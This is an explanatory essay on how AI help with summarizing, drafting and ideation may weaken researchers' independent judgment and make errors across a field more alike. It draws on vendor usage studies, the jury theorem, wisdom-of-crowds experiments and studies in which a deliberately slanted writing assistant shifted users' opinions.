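# AI Drafting, Summarizing and Note-Taking and the Independence of Researchers' Judgment

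## How researchers use AI, and what independent judgment means

A language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, and Claude, made by Anthropic, are well-known products built on such models. Researchers in most fields now use them to read papers, write code, edit manuscripts and, less often, work out what to study. This appears to save a good deal of time. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) in *AI in Science*, a Google study, estimated the saving at nearly seven hours a week. But heavy use might leave researchers holding conclusions they did not really reach themselves, and it might make different researchers' conclusions more alike. Both possibilities matter in any science, but especially in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, because alignment researchers use models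 to evaluate other models.

### One literature review, step by step

Suppose a medical researcher wants to know whether a common blood-pressure drug slows memory loss in older patients. She has a model summarize ten papers, turn the summary into notes, and draft an argument from the notes. She then edits the draft herself.

Most of the selection happens in the summary. Each paper contains several results, from different tests at different dates, and the summary reports one or two of them. It may give "improved memory scores" for a paper whose authors stressed that the improvement had disappeared after a year. Had she read the papers, she might also have noticed that four of the six favourable ones drew on the same patient registry, which makes them closer to one piece of evidence than four. A summary with a paragraph for each paper could easily miss that.

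When an AI model organizes a researcher's notes, the headings it produces determine which comparisons will be easy later. Grouping the notes by dose hides the contrast between randomized trials and looser observational studies, while grouping them by study design makes it the first thing she sees. She might have chosen either arrangement herself, but here it came from the model.

The draft then supplies a thesis. "The evidence is promising but mixed" and "the effect appears mainly in the weaker studies" could both be fair readings of the same ten papers, and the draft will open with one of them. The draft also determines which objection gets a reply and whether a result "suggests" or "shows" something.

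Finally, she edits the draft. She cuts a paragraph, softens a claim and adds a reference she knows. She makes these decisions herself, but they are about a text that already exists. She never wrote down what she would have concluded on her own, so she has nothing to compare the draft with.

All of this can happen even when the model makes no mistakes. A human research assistant also selects and arranges material, as does anyone who writes a review article. Models differ in scale, because a handful of them now help a large share of researchers in every field, while an assistant helps one research group.

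### What the usage records show

The companies that sell AI models have the best records of how scientists use them, and in late 2026 they published several analyses. These analyses count messages or sessions by type but do not follow a single argument from summary to finished draft. They can therefore show that each step is common, but not how often researchers do the steps in sequence.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT on a plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), reports 28% for reading and learning and 27% for writing and communication. The 28% covers more than summaries because the reading category is broad.

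The figure that drew most attention was that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, according to OpenAI's own summary page, *Science at the Frontier*. 智东西 notes that three relevant messages during the study period were enough to be counted, which is a low bar. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) cites OpenAI figures for June and July 2026 in which ideation and hypothesis generation made up only 7% of ChatGPT requests for scientific research. Those figures may cover a different set of users from the 1,819 scientists, but the two results together suggest that many scientists use ChatGPT for ideas sometimes and few do so most of the time.

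The kind of help scientists asked for matters more to their independence than how often they asked. In about 36% of the ideation messages, the scientist had an idea and wanted ChatGPT to refine it. In about 35%, the scientist had a specific question and wanted help with it, and in about 23%, the scientist asked ChatGPT to propose what to research. The remaining 6% or so fitted none of these categories. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often asked for proposals while they were still exploring directions, but mostly brought their own question or idea once they were developing something specific. ChatGPT's proposals therefore tend to come early, when researchers' own views are least formed and give them the least to test the proposals against.

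The study also gives a rough measure of how often scientists question or check AI output. On average, they followed up on about one third of requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision; for writing tasks, 智东西 reports 38%. These figures leave out anything done outside the chat, such as checking a claim in the original paper or rewriting a paragraph in a separate document. A follow-up is also not proof of scrutiny, since "Make it shorter" presumably counts as a request for revision. In the accompanying survey, 45.4% of respondents named the time needed to check and correct output as a difficulty, more than named any other, which suggests that scientists do a good deal of checking.

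Three limits apply to all of these numbers. First, the scientists were volunteers on a free plan. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) explains that, after more than 13,000 applications, the company would choose its first 10,000-seat cohort by lottery, but choosing randomly among people who asked for the tool does not make the group typical of scientists. Second, software sorted the messages and no person read them. This protected the scientists' privacy, but it also meant that nobody could check the labels by hand, as outside researchers pointed out in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026). Third, the study is the vendor's own, and all three authors work for OpenAI, one of them as a paid contractor. The finding that scientists "remain involved" is the most welcome one for a vendor, and it rests on the follow-up measure, which is the hardest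 to interpret.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a comparable analysis published in the same month, covers some 207,000 research sessions, which an automatic classifier sorted by field and task. A Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, reports that writing and communication took up 32.0% of sessions in Claude's general interface, twice the 16.0% of research time that Anthropic estimates scientists spend on it. The largest single task was drafting manuscripts, at 18.6%. Ideation made up only 4.2% of sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), although the 528 scientists in an accompanying survey ranked it first in importance for research results. Anthropic's suggested reasons include that some scientists prefer to develop ideas themselves and that idea generation may happen in sessions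 labelled as other tasks.

On 5,000 synthetic transcripts with known labels, the classifier identified the right field 83% of the time but the right task only 69% of the time, so the exact share for manuscript drafting is uncertain, though the broad categories are more reliable. The sample also covers only individual subscriptions, so it excludes scientists who use Claude through a university's account.

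The 68% from OpenAI and the 4.2% from Anthropic do not conflict, since the first is a share of people and the second a share of sessions. The figures for writing are harder to reconcile. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* reports that research communication makes up just 14% of Gemini interactions in Google's data. The gap is probably due partly to different categories and partly to different users. Writing and reading with a model now seem to be ordinary research activities, but usage logs cannot show how much of the thinking researchers also leave to the model.

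### Two senses of independence

The word "independent" covers two different things here, and arguments about AI often slide from one to the other.

In one sense, a researcher's view is independent if she formed it from the evidence and could defend it without the AI tool. She can still learn from textbooks, colleagues and models, as everyone does. A view that a model first suggested can become her own once she has gone through the evidence and knows what would change her mind.

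The other sense of independence applies to a group, whose members are independent if their errors have no common source, so that when one is wrong the others are not especially likely to be wrong on the same point. Error correlation is the degree to which two judges tend to be wrong on the same questions or in the same direction.

Either can fail while the other holds. Suppose three researchers answer the same ten yes-or-no questions about a body of literature, and each gets two wrong. In one version, all three read every paper on their list carefully and can defend every answer, but a model compiled each list and left out the same two failed replications. All three therefore get the same two questions wrong. When they compare answers, they find complete agreement and take it as confirmation.

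In another version, none of the three researchers has read anything. One copied the answers from a model, another from a former supervisor, and the third from an old textbook. None of them could defend their answers under brief questioning. But their sources happen to err on different questions, so at least two of the three are right on each of the ten, and a majority vote gives a perfect score.

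Asking a researcher to explain her reasoning is a decent test of personal independence, but it is nearly useless for detecting shared error, since the careful readers in the first version would pass it easily. Detecting shared error requires comparing several people's mistakes, which requires knowing the right answers or at least having a source that the group did not use.

Independence in either sense is also different from being right. A researcher may become more accurate by deferring to a model that is more reliable than she is on some question, just as most scientists sensibly defer to a statistician. But she also becomes less able to notice when the model fails, and her colleagues lose someone who might have disagreed.

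### Three routes to harm

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to reduce the mental work that a task demands. It does harm when the skipped work would have taught the person something she needed. The researcher with ten papers would have found out about the shared registry by reading them herself. If she relies on the tool for long enough, she may also become worse at reading papers critically without it. This decline in unaided ability is called deskilling, and offloading can lead to it over time but does not always do so.

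Latent persuasion is a change in a person's views caused by a tool that makes some opinions easier to express than others, often without anyone intending it. Even a writer who is working hard may keep a suggested sentence because it is close enough to what she meant, build the next paragraph on it, and end up believing something slightly different from what she believed at the start. Unlike ordinary persuasion, latent persuasion may not present an argument that she could inspect and reject.

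Homogenization means that people's texts, ideas or judgments become more alike. It is visible only when comparing different people's work, and any one person's work may even have improved. Offloading and latent persuasion can both cause it when many people use the same tool, but it can also arise without either. If a hundred researchers ask one model for promising topics and each carefully chooses the best from much the same list, the field still narrows. In the report by 许, the scientific-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik responded to the OpenAI findings by warning that research could cluster on the same popular topics.

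Some models produce a narrower list of ideas than others. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, found that models without a reasoning stage produced similar ideas, while reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, covered a wider range. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a tilt toward safer questions, which would make research more alike, but also more insights from across fields, which might make it more varied. Similar prose is weak evidence of similar judgment, because two papers can share phrases that a model often uses and still disagree about the result.

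### Uses that may differ in risk

"Using AI for research" is too broad a category to assess for risk. *LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of 816 published authors, sorted the uses into information seeking, editing, ideation and framing, direct writing, data cleaning and analysis, and data generation. Information seeking and editing were the most frequent. For questions about judgment, it helps to divide reading and writing further, according to what the researcher contributes and what the output is used to decide.

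| Use | What the researcher brings | What the output settles | Likely concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | Papers she may not have read | Which findings count, and how firmly | Offloaded reading; omissions that others share |
| Note-taking | A paper, talk or discussion | What is worth keeping, and under which heading | Offloaded selection |
| Drafting | Notes or a short instruction | Thesis, order, emphasis | Latent persuasion; offloaded reasoning |
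| Editing | A text with its claims in place | Wording, sometimes the strength of a claim | Similar prose; small shifts in meaning |
| Criticism | A position and her reasons for it | Which objections she hears | Blind spots that others share |

The last column gives reasonable expectations, not findings. They are based mainly on whether the researcher commits to a view before the model produces anything. She does in editing and criticism, so she can compare her view with the output, but she often does not in summarizing and drafting.

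These uses are harder to separate in practice. A request to make a paragraph clearer can produce one that makes a stronger claim. Even the companies' own figures on drafting differ depending on who labels the work. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, editing prose was the most common use after writing code, and only a third of those who used AI had ever drafted prose with it. Yet manuscript drafting was the largest single task in Anthropic's session records. The survey covered a narrower set of fields, took place half a year earlier, and counted people rather than sessions. Researchers may well also use "editing" for some of what a classifier labels "drafting". Anyone who studies the risks of these uses, or writes rules about them, has to decide who determines what counts as editing and what counts as drafting.

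The strongest case for AI improving independent judgment is its use as a critic, because researchers who have to answer objections usually come to understand their own positions better. But more than a quarter of the scientists in the OpenAI study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, which brings the model's criticism into peer review as well. An objection that a widely used model fails to generate may then go unraised both when a paper is written and when a journal reviews it.

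## Why a research community needs errors that differ

Colleagues cannot correct errors that come from a blind spot they all share, however many colleagues there are. Simple statistics show how much a group loses even when its members' errors overlap only slightly.

### What a hundred researchers are worth

Suppose n researchers each estimate the same quantity, such as the effect of a drug, and someone averages their estimates. Assume that each researcher's error is zero on average and has the same variance, v (the average squared error), and that the correlation between any two researchers' errors is r. At r = 0 the researchers' errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 everyone makes the same error.

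The variance of the sum of all n errors has two parts. Each researcher's own error contributes v, or nv in total. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of researchers contributes a further rv, because errors that lean the same way add up instead of cancelling. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance for the average:

variance of the group's error = v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m fully independent researchers, r is zero and the variance is just v/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the number of independent researchers who would do as well as the actual group:

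effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, 100 researchers are equivalent to 100/10.9, or about 9, independent ones. Two colleagues comparing their past mistakes would probably not notice a correlation this weak. Recruiting more people barely helps, because averaging removes the errors peculiar to each person but leaves the errors everyone shares. At the same correlation, 1,000 researchers are equivalent to 9.9 independent ones, and no group can exceed 1/r, which here is 10.

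An increase in the correlation between errors does the most harm when the correlation starts near zero. Going from 0 to 0.1 reduces the effective number from 100 to about 9, while going from 0.3 to 0.4 reduces that number only from 3.3 to 2.5. No real field starts at zero, because its members read the same journals and often trained in the same few laboratories. The harm from a shared AI model therefore depends partly on how correlated the field's errors already were.

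A similar result holds for yes-or-no questions. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published what is now known as the jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of voters each have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that they err independently. Then the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, a majority of eleven about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. (If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.)

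The theorem depends heavily on the independence condition. Suppose 30 of the 101 voters stop judging for themselves and copy a model that is also right 60% of the time. Each is still as accurate as before, but whenever the model is wrong, all 30 are wrong together. The majority is then right only if at least 51 of the other 71 voters are right, which happens about 3% of the time. Overall, the majority is now right about 61% of the time, compared with 60% for a single voter.

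Even a much better model does not fully fix this. If the 30 copy a model that is right 90% of the time, the average voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 69%, but the majority's accuracy still falls from 98% to about 90%. These figures exaggerate the loss for real researchers, who were never fully independent, but they show that group accuracy can fall even as individual accuracy rises.

### Better estimates, worse average

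The same thing can happen with numerical estimates. The social scientist Scott Page, in *The Difference* (2007), popularized an identity that he called the diversity prediction theorem:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. This identity is simple algebra and, as Becker (2018) points out in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, it does not require the members to be independent. The average estimate can therefore never have a larger squared error than the members have on average. Anything that makes estimates more alike also has to reduce the members' average squared error by at least as much as it reduces the variance, or the group's estimate gets worse.

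Suppose the true value is 50 and four researchers estimate 30, 45, 60 and 75. Their average is 52.5. Each then reads a draft written by a model and moves their estimate halfway towards the figure in the draft. The table shows what happens when that figure is 40 and when it is 48.

| | Before the draft | Draft gives 40 | Draft gives 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 30, 45, 60, 75 | 35, 42.5, 50, 57.5 | 39, 46.5, 54, 61.5 |
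| Group average | 52.5 | 46.25 | 50.25 |
| Average individual squared error | 287.5 | 84.4 | 70.4 |
| Variance of the estimates | 281.25 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| Group's squared error | 6.25 | 14.06 | 0.06 |

With the draft at 40, three of the four researchers end up closer to the truth, and the average individual squared error falls by more than two thirds, but the group's squared error more than doubles. With the draft at 48, both the individual and group errors fall. The variance falls by the same amount in both cases because it depends only on how far people move toward the draft, not on the draft's value.

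The general condition for the group to gain follows from its average alone. If everyone moves a fraction w of the way towards the draft, the group's new error is (1 − w) times its old error plus w times the draft's error. The group gains when the new error is smaller in size than the old one, which means the draft must move the average towards the truth, but not so far past it that the average ends up at least as wrong on the other side. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) gives much the same condition for human groups in which one person has outsized influence.

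The more heavily a group relies on a source, the more accurate that source has to be to help. In this example, where everyone moves halfway toward the draft's figure, any figure between 42.5 and 52.5 improves the group's average. A draft that gives 44 therefore helps, even though it is further from the truth than the original average. If the researchers moved only a tenth of the way, any figure between 2.5 and 52.5 would help. If they adopted the draft's figure outright, it would have to be between 47.5 and 52.5, and so more accurate than their original average.

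None of the four would have an obvious reason to refuse the draft, since most of them gain from it. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of research on how networks shape belief, describes a similar conflict in models of information cascades. People take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Someone who has drawn two blue marbles and one red, but has heard three people in a row announce "red", should also announce "red" because it is her best guess, but doing so hides her own draw from everyone who follows. As a result, a group of perfectly rational people can settle on the wrong colour even when their combined draws favoured the right one. In experiments, participants who ignored the earlier announcements and reported what they had drawn sometimes helped those who came later.

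### When crowds see each other's answers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. The researchers put 144 students at ETH Zurich in groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students gave five estimates for each question. They earned money only for accuracy, so they had no incentive to conform. Between estimates, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everybody's estimates on two others, and nothing on the remaining two.

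Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread of the estimates without significantly reducing the group's error. Lorenz and colleagues also scored each group by how centrally the truth lay among its twelve estimates. The best possible score was 6, and groups that saw others' answers scored about one point lower than groups that did not. Yet seeing those answers made the students more confident. Anyone who asked such a group for advice would get confident answers that agreed closely, and would have little reason to suspect that the agreement came from copying.

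The group's error did fall slightly when students saw the average, because the average tended to be wrong in the opposite direction from most of their guesses, which fits the condition above. Most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high, so the average tended to be much too high. On the murder question, first guesses had an arithmetic mean of 838, while the true figure was 198. The geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses less weight, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues explain that the inflated average pulled the typical guess upwards, towards the truth.

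*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) describes the main result as a surprise, because earlier research had found that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improved accuracy. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, then reported that influence could reliably improve a crowd's estimates if nobody dominated the group. Their participants answered estimation questions online before and after seeing what others in their network thought. The group average became more accurate when everyone had equal influence, but was more likely to get worse when a few central people had most of the influence.

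According to Becker's dissertation, which includes this experiment, the group average improved because people with more accurate estimates changed them less, so the average moved towards those who knew more. But this gain may not be dependable. In a second experiment, on financial forecasts, individuals became more accurate but the group average did not noticeably improve. Becker allows that the effect may have been too weak to detect against the noise in such forecasts.

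An AI model that everyone consults is more like the central person than an equal colleague, because it influences all of its users while no single user has much influence on it. The centralized result is therefore more worrying for research. But the resistance of better-informed people could matter here too. In the example with the draft at 40, suppose the two researchers closest to the truth, at 45 and 60, had kept their estimates while the other two moved halfway. The average would have been 49.4, and the group's squared error would have fallen from 6.25 to about 0.4. Experiments on trivia questions cannot settle whether the researchers who know most about a question are also the ones who resist a model's answer.

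In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues tried to reconcile the conflicting findings by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that groups did better with concentrated influence when the initial estimates had a long tail of extreme values, and with equal influence when the estimates were spread more evenly around the middle. This is because a few wild guesses can ruin a simple average, but one dominant person is unlikely to have made one of them.

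This supports using a shared source on questions where some researchers are likely to be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. The theory does not apply perfectly to AI models, because its dominant person is a randomly chosen member of the group, whose errors differ from one question to the next. A model could err in the same direction on every question of a certain kind. The experiments also used only numerical questions with known answers, and much of what researchers disagree about has no known answer.

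### Spreading out, and agreeing slowly

Researchers also have to choose what to work on, and here too, individually sensible choices can produce a poor result for the community. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community is often better off when some of its members pursue the less promising approach.

Suppose ten chemists want to work out the structure of a molecule. If all ten use method A, they have a 62% chance of success. If only eight use it, the chance is still 60%. The other two could try method B, which would give them a 20% chance. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is then 68%. But if each chemist simply chooses the method more likely to succeed, all ten will choose A.

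Kitcher suggested that ambition can solve the problem. A chemist using method B would share any credit with one colleague instead of seven. Her expected share is roughly 10%, compared with 7.5% for those using method A. Scientists who want credit may therefore spread themselves across methods better than scientists who only want to choose the method most likely to succeed. A model that advised all ten chemists to use method A would be right about which method is more promising, but could still leave the community worse off.

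Kevin Zollman, also a philosopher, simulated what happens as results come in, in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007). The simulated researchers can be pictured as doctors choosing between an old drug with a known success rate of 50% and a new one whose rate is in fact 50.1%. The doctors do not know whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she believes is better, then updates her belief using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.

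A doctor who uses the old drug learns nothing about the new one. If an unlucky run of results persuades everyone to go back to the old drug, nobody collects further evidence and the mistake becomes permanent. When all the doctors see all the results, one misleading batch can persuade the whole group at once. When they form a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results, some of them will probably keep using the new drug long enough for better evidence to arrive. In simulations with ten doctors, the group settled on the better drug about 89% of the time with full sharing and about 97% with the ring, though the ring took longer to agree.

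Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit of sharing less mostly disappeared. The model is therefore weak support for the idea that scientists should talk to each other less. With ten doctors, raising the new drug's success rate to 51% reduced the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% there was none. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the ring led to the better drug in 100% of runs and full sharing in 99.12%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and full sharing took 20.

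Restricting contact therefore helps only when the problem is hard, which in this model means few researchers, little data per round and a small difference between the options. Rosenstock and colleagues also object that ignoring good data seems least sensible in these cases. They would rather have researchers keep testing both options, or have the community apply stricter standards of evidence before it settles a question. In a 2025 review, Zollman accepts that the value of diversity depends on how hard the problem is, and cites several laboratory experiments in which limiting what participants could see of one another's work sometimes improved the group's results on search problems.

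Both sides agree that variety needs to last for a while, though not for ever. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that measures to preserve variety can do harm when they delay agreement on a theory that works.

The reply by Rosenstock and colleagues is less reassuring about the use of AI models than it first appears. The doctors in these simulations share raw, unbiased results, so accumulating data eventually outweigh misleading batches. Researchers who read a model's summaries share a selection of the results. If the summaries regularly leave out failed replications, reading more of them will not correct the error. Full sharing of data and heavy use of one summarizer might both look like a well-connected community, but only full sharing provides the unbiased results that allow large groups in the simulations to recover from misleading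 batches.

### Monocultures of knowing

In all these models, the researchers know what their options are. The anthropologist Messeri and the psychologist Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI could narrow scientists' options without their noticing. They analyse how scientists write about AI's potential and distinguish four hopes, which are that AI will digest the literature and suggest hypotheses, stand in for human participants or other data, analyse datasets too large for people, and judge papers and proposals. Summarizing and idea generation belong to the first hope, and peer review to the last.

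Messeri and Crockett start from the fact that nobody can know everything, so scientists have to trust other people's knowledge. It is easy to trust AI tools in this way because they appear objective and free of human limits. But people who rely on knowledge held elsewhere tend to overestimate their own. In some experiments that Messeri and Crockett cite, online participants felt that they understood a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it. In others, people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for knowledge. Students who answered test questions with AI assistance also overestimated what they knew.

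Messeri and Crockett argue that if AI makes some kinds of research faster and cheaper, those kinds will become more common across the research community. They call the result a monoculture of knowing, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. Something similar happened in social science as online studies spread. Questionnaires became more common and direct observation of behaviour less common, because questionnaires are easier to put online. With AI, Messeri and Crockett expect questions that suit quantification and prediction to crowd out those that need context or close interpretation.

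They also describe a monoculture of knowers, in which AI tools replace people who have different backgrounds and training. The tools reflect their developers' assumptions and those in their training data, but scientists may think the tools are neutral.

On this account, these monocultures are dangerous because they are hard to see from inside. Scientists may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can help to test. Messeri and Crockett call this an illusion of exploratory breadth. They do not think better models would fix this, because people trust a more capable tool more. Competent users would not be enough either. A researcher who uses AI only for code she could have written herself takes little personal risk, but by saving time this way she still tilts her field towards the work that AI makes easy.

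Some steps of this argument have better evidence than others. Psychologists have tested the claim that people overestimate their own knowledge, though mostly on students and members of the public. Messeri and Crockett's claim that science as a whole will narrow was a prediction, made before there was much research on actual scientists. Researchers have since measured how much people's ideas and texts become alike, and the results vary by task. The Zurich experiment gives the argument some indirect support, because its participants also became more confident as their answers converged, without any matching gain in accuracy.

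### The case for a better shared source

The strongest defence of a shared model is that hardly anyone uses the average opinion of a field. A doctor who reads one paper will act on that paper, so the figure that matters for her patients in the four-researcher example is the average individual squared error. That error fell from 287.5 to 84.4 even with the worse draft, although the group average became less accurate.

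Variety also has drawbacks. In the simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues, 100 doctors gained less than one percentage point of reliability from the ring and took about a hundred times as many rounds. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) worry about homogenization in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, but they grant that too much diversity makes coordination and communication harder and that some standardization can help. A shared source may also be easier to repair. If a developer corrects a model's mistake, all the model's users benefit, whereas a hundred separate misconceptions must each be corrected.

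Finally, the variety that a model displaces may be worth less than it seems. In the jury example, if 30 of the 101 independent voters copied a model, it would have to be right about 98% of the time for the majority to remain at least as accurate. But if the errors of a field's hundred researchers already have a correlation of 0.3, those researchers are worth only about three independent ones. A majority of three independent voters from the jury example is right about 65% of the time, so a model that is right 90% of the time would be a large improvement even if everybody copied it.

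This is a good argument for using an accurate model on a question that someone has to answer now, but a weaker one for questions that a field returns to over many years. Science does combine judgments over time, through replications, literature reviews and disputes between laboratories, and these work only if some of the people involved would not have made the original mistake. If everyone copies a model that is right 90% of the time, the whole field is wrong on one question in ten, and the developer who could repair the model may not find out. Similarly, a researcher who checks the verdicts of a model grader, a language model used to score another model's output, adds little if she and the grader tend to miss the same failures.

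## Experiments on writers' opinions

The worked examples in the previous section assumed that people move towards a model's answer. Experiments with writing assistants test whether writers' opinions shift in this way when the model only offers to finish a sentence, without giving advice.

### An assistant that took sides

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) introduced the term latent persuasion in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They recruited 1,506 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 people wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested a continuation of their text whenever they paused for about a second. They could accept a suggestion one word at a time,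 ask for another or keep typing. Roughly half of the people with an assistant received suggestions that presented social media as good for society, and the others received suggestions that presented it as bad.

The researchers created the slant with only two hidden instructions. They placed the first before each participant's text, telling GPT-3 to explain why social media is good (or bad). GPT-3 still tended to follow participants who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted the second just before the latest sentence. Of the complete sentences the assistant suggested, 86% took the intended side.

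Another 500 people judged which opinion each sentence in the posts expressed. The control group, who wrote without an assistant, argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Participants with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

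Participants then answered an opinion survey without the assistant. Among those who had used the positive assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Cohen's d measures the size of such effects by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread within a group. It was about 0.5 for the posts and 0.2 for the survey answers. If opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that the average user of the assistant leans further towards its side than 58% of the control group. With a d of 0.5, that figure is 69%. The assistant therefore shifted the posts more than twice as much as the opinions, so some participants had probably written things that they did not fully believe a few minutes later.

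Participants earned a flat fee for a six-minute task, which gave them a reason to accept whatever text was suggested, and this explains part of the effect on their posts. The posts of participants who finished in under 160 seconds shifted most, by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the posts of those who took four to six minutes still shifted by 0.20. Participants also wrote an average of 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5% whole.

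Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those whose view it supported found its suggestions unbalanced, as did only 30% of those whose view it opposed. About a third of the first group and about a fifth of the second thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

The experiment had two weaknesses. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for participants' opinions before the task, because stating a view might have made participants stick to it. They instead asked participants afterwards to recall what they had believed, and the assistant seems to have shifted those recollections slightly too. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but it cannot show how much any one person's opinion changed. The assistant also supplied arguments, so participants might have changed their minds simply because they found those arguments convincing.

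### Two larger experiments

Several of the same researchers dealt with both problems in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total and preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting data.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. Some wrote unaided. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to favour such tests. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments, then wrote without the assistant. In the final survey, where the researchers hid the topic among unrelated questions, people who had used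 the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group on a five-point scale. That is about the same as half of them moving one step, for instance from "not sure" towards "yes".

The fixed list had a weaker effect on people's opinions than the assistant did. If people had changed their minds only because they learned good arguments, the list should have worked about as well. But the comparison does not show why the assistant had more influence. People may skim a list, whereas a suggestion appears next to the cursor just when the writer is looking for something to say.

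About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. These people selected themselves, so they could have differed from the control group in other ways. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none started out further from the model's position than the average participant, which would make their shift harder to attribute to self-selection.

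For the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, but the control group did not move.

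About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers had expected a warning to help, as similar warnings do against misinformation. They warned some participants before the task and others right after it, but neither warning reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

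How much this counts against warnings depends on what they said. Science News compares the wording to the general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which gives readers no specific error to correct for. Naaman and Dolan describe a more specific warning that the assistant was biased. Even a specific warning is hard to act on, because people can correct for the assistant's influence only if they know what they would have thought without it. A researcher who edits a model's draft of her literature review has the same problem. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI model for help, and researchers have since begun to test versions of this practice.

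A shift of this size matters more in a group that shares a model than in one person, because averaging the group's judgments does not remove it. Averaging the judgments of 100 otherwise independent researchers would reduce their own errors to about a tenth of an individual's typical error. If one model pushed them all in the same direction by a fifth of that typical error, roughly the size of the shift in the 2023 survey, the push would be twice as large as the error left by averaging.

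### From forming ideas to judging them

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied what people do while such an assistant is running. Nineteen people from Britain and the United States wrote about social media with an assistant of the 2023 design. Each then watched a replay of their session, which an interviewer paused at particular moments to ask what they had been thinking.

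Most writers began with their own ideas, such as friends made during the pandemic. A suggestion usually appeared before they had finished planning a sentence, and they stopped to read the suggestion. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one said.

Participants then decided whether to keep the suggestion, usually by whether they agreed with it. They applied this standard loosely, and some kept sentences merely because nothing in them contradicted what they had planned to say. One participant intended to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong". Fluent prose also encouraged participants to accept suggestions. One took it as a sign that the assistant knew the subject and, after about four sentences, began accepting suggestions without reading them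 to the end.

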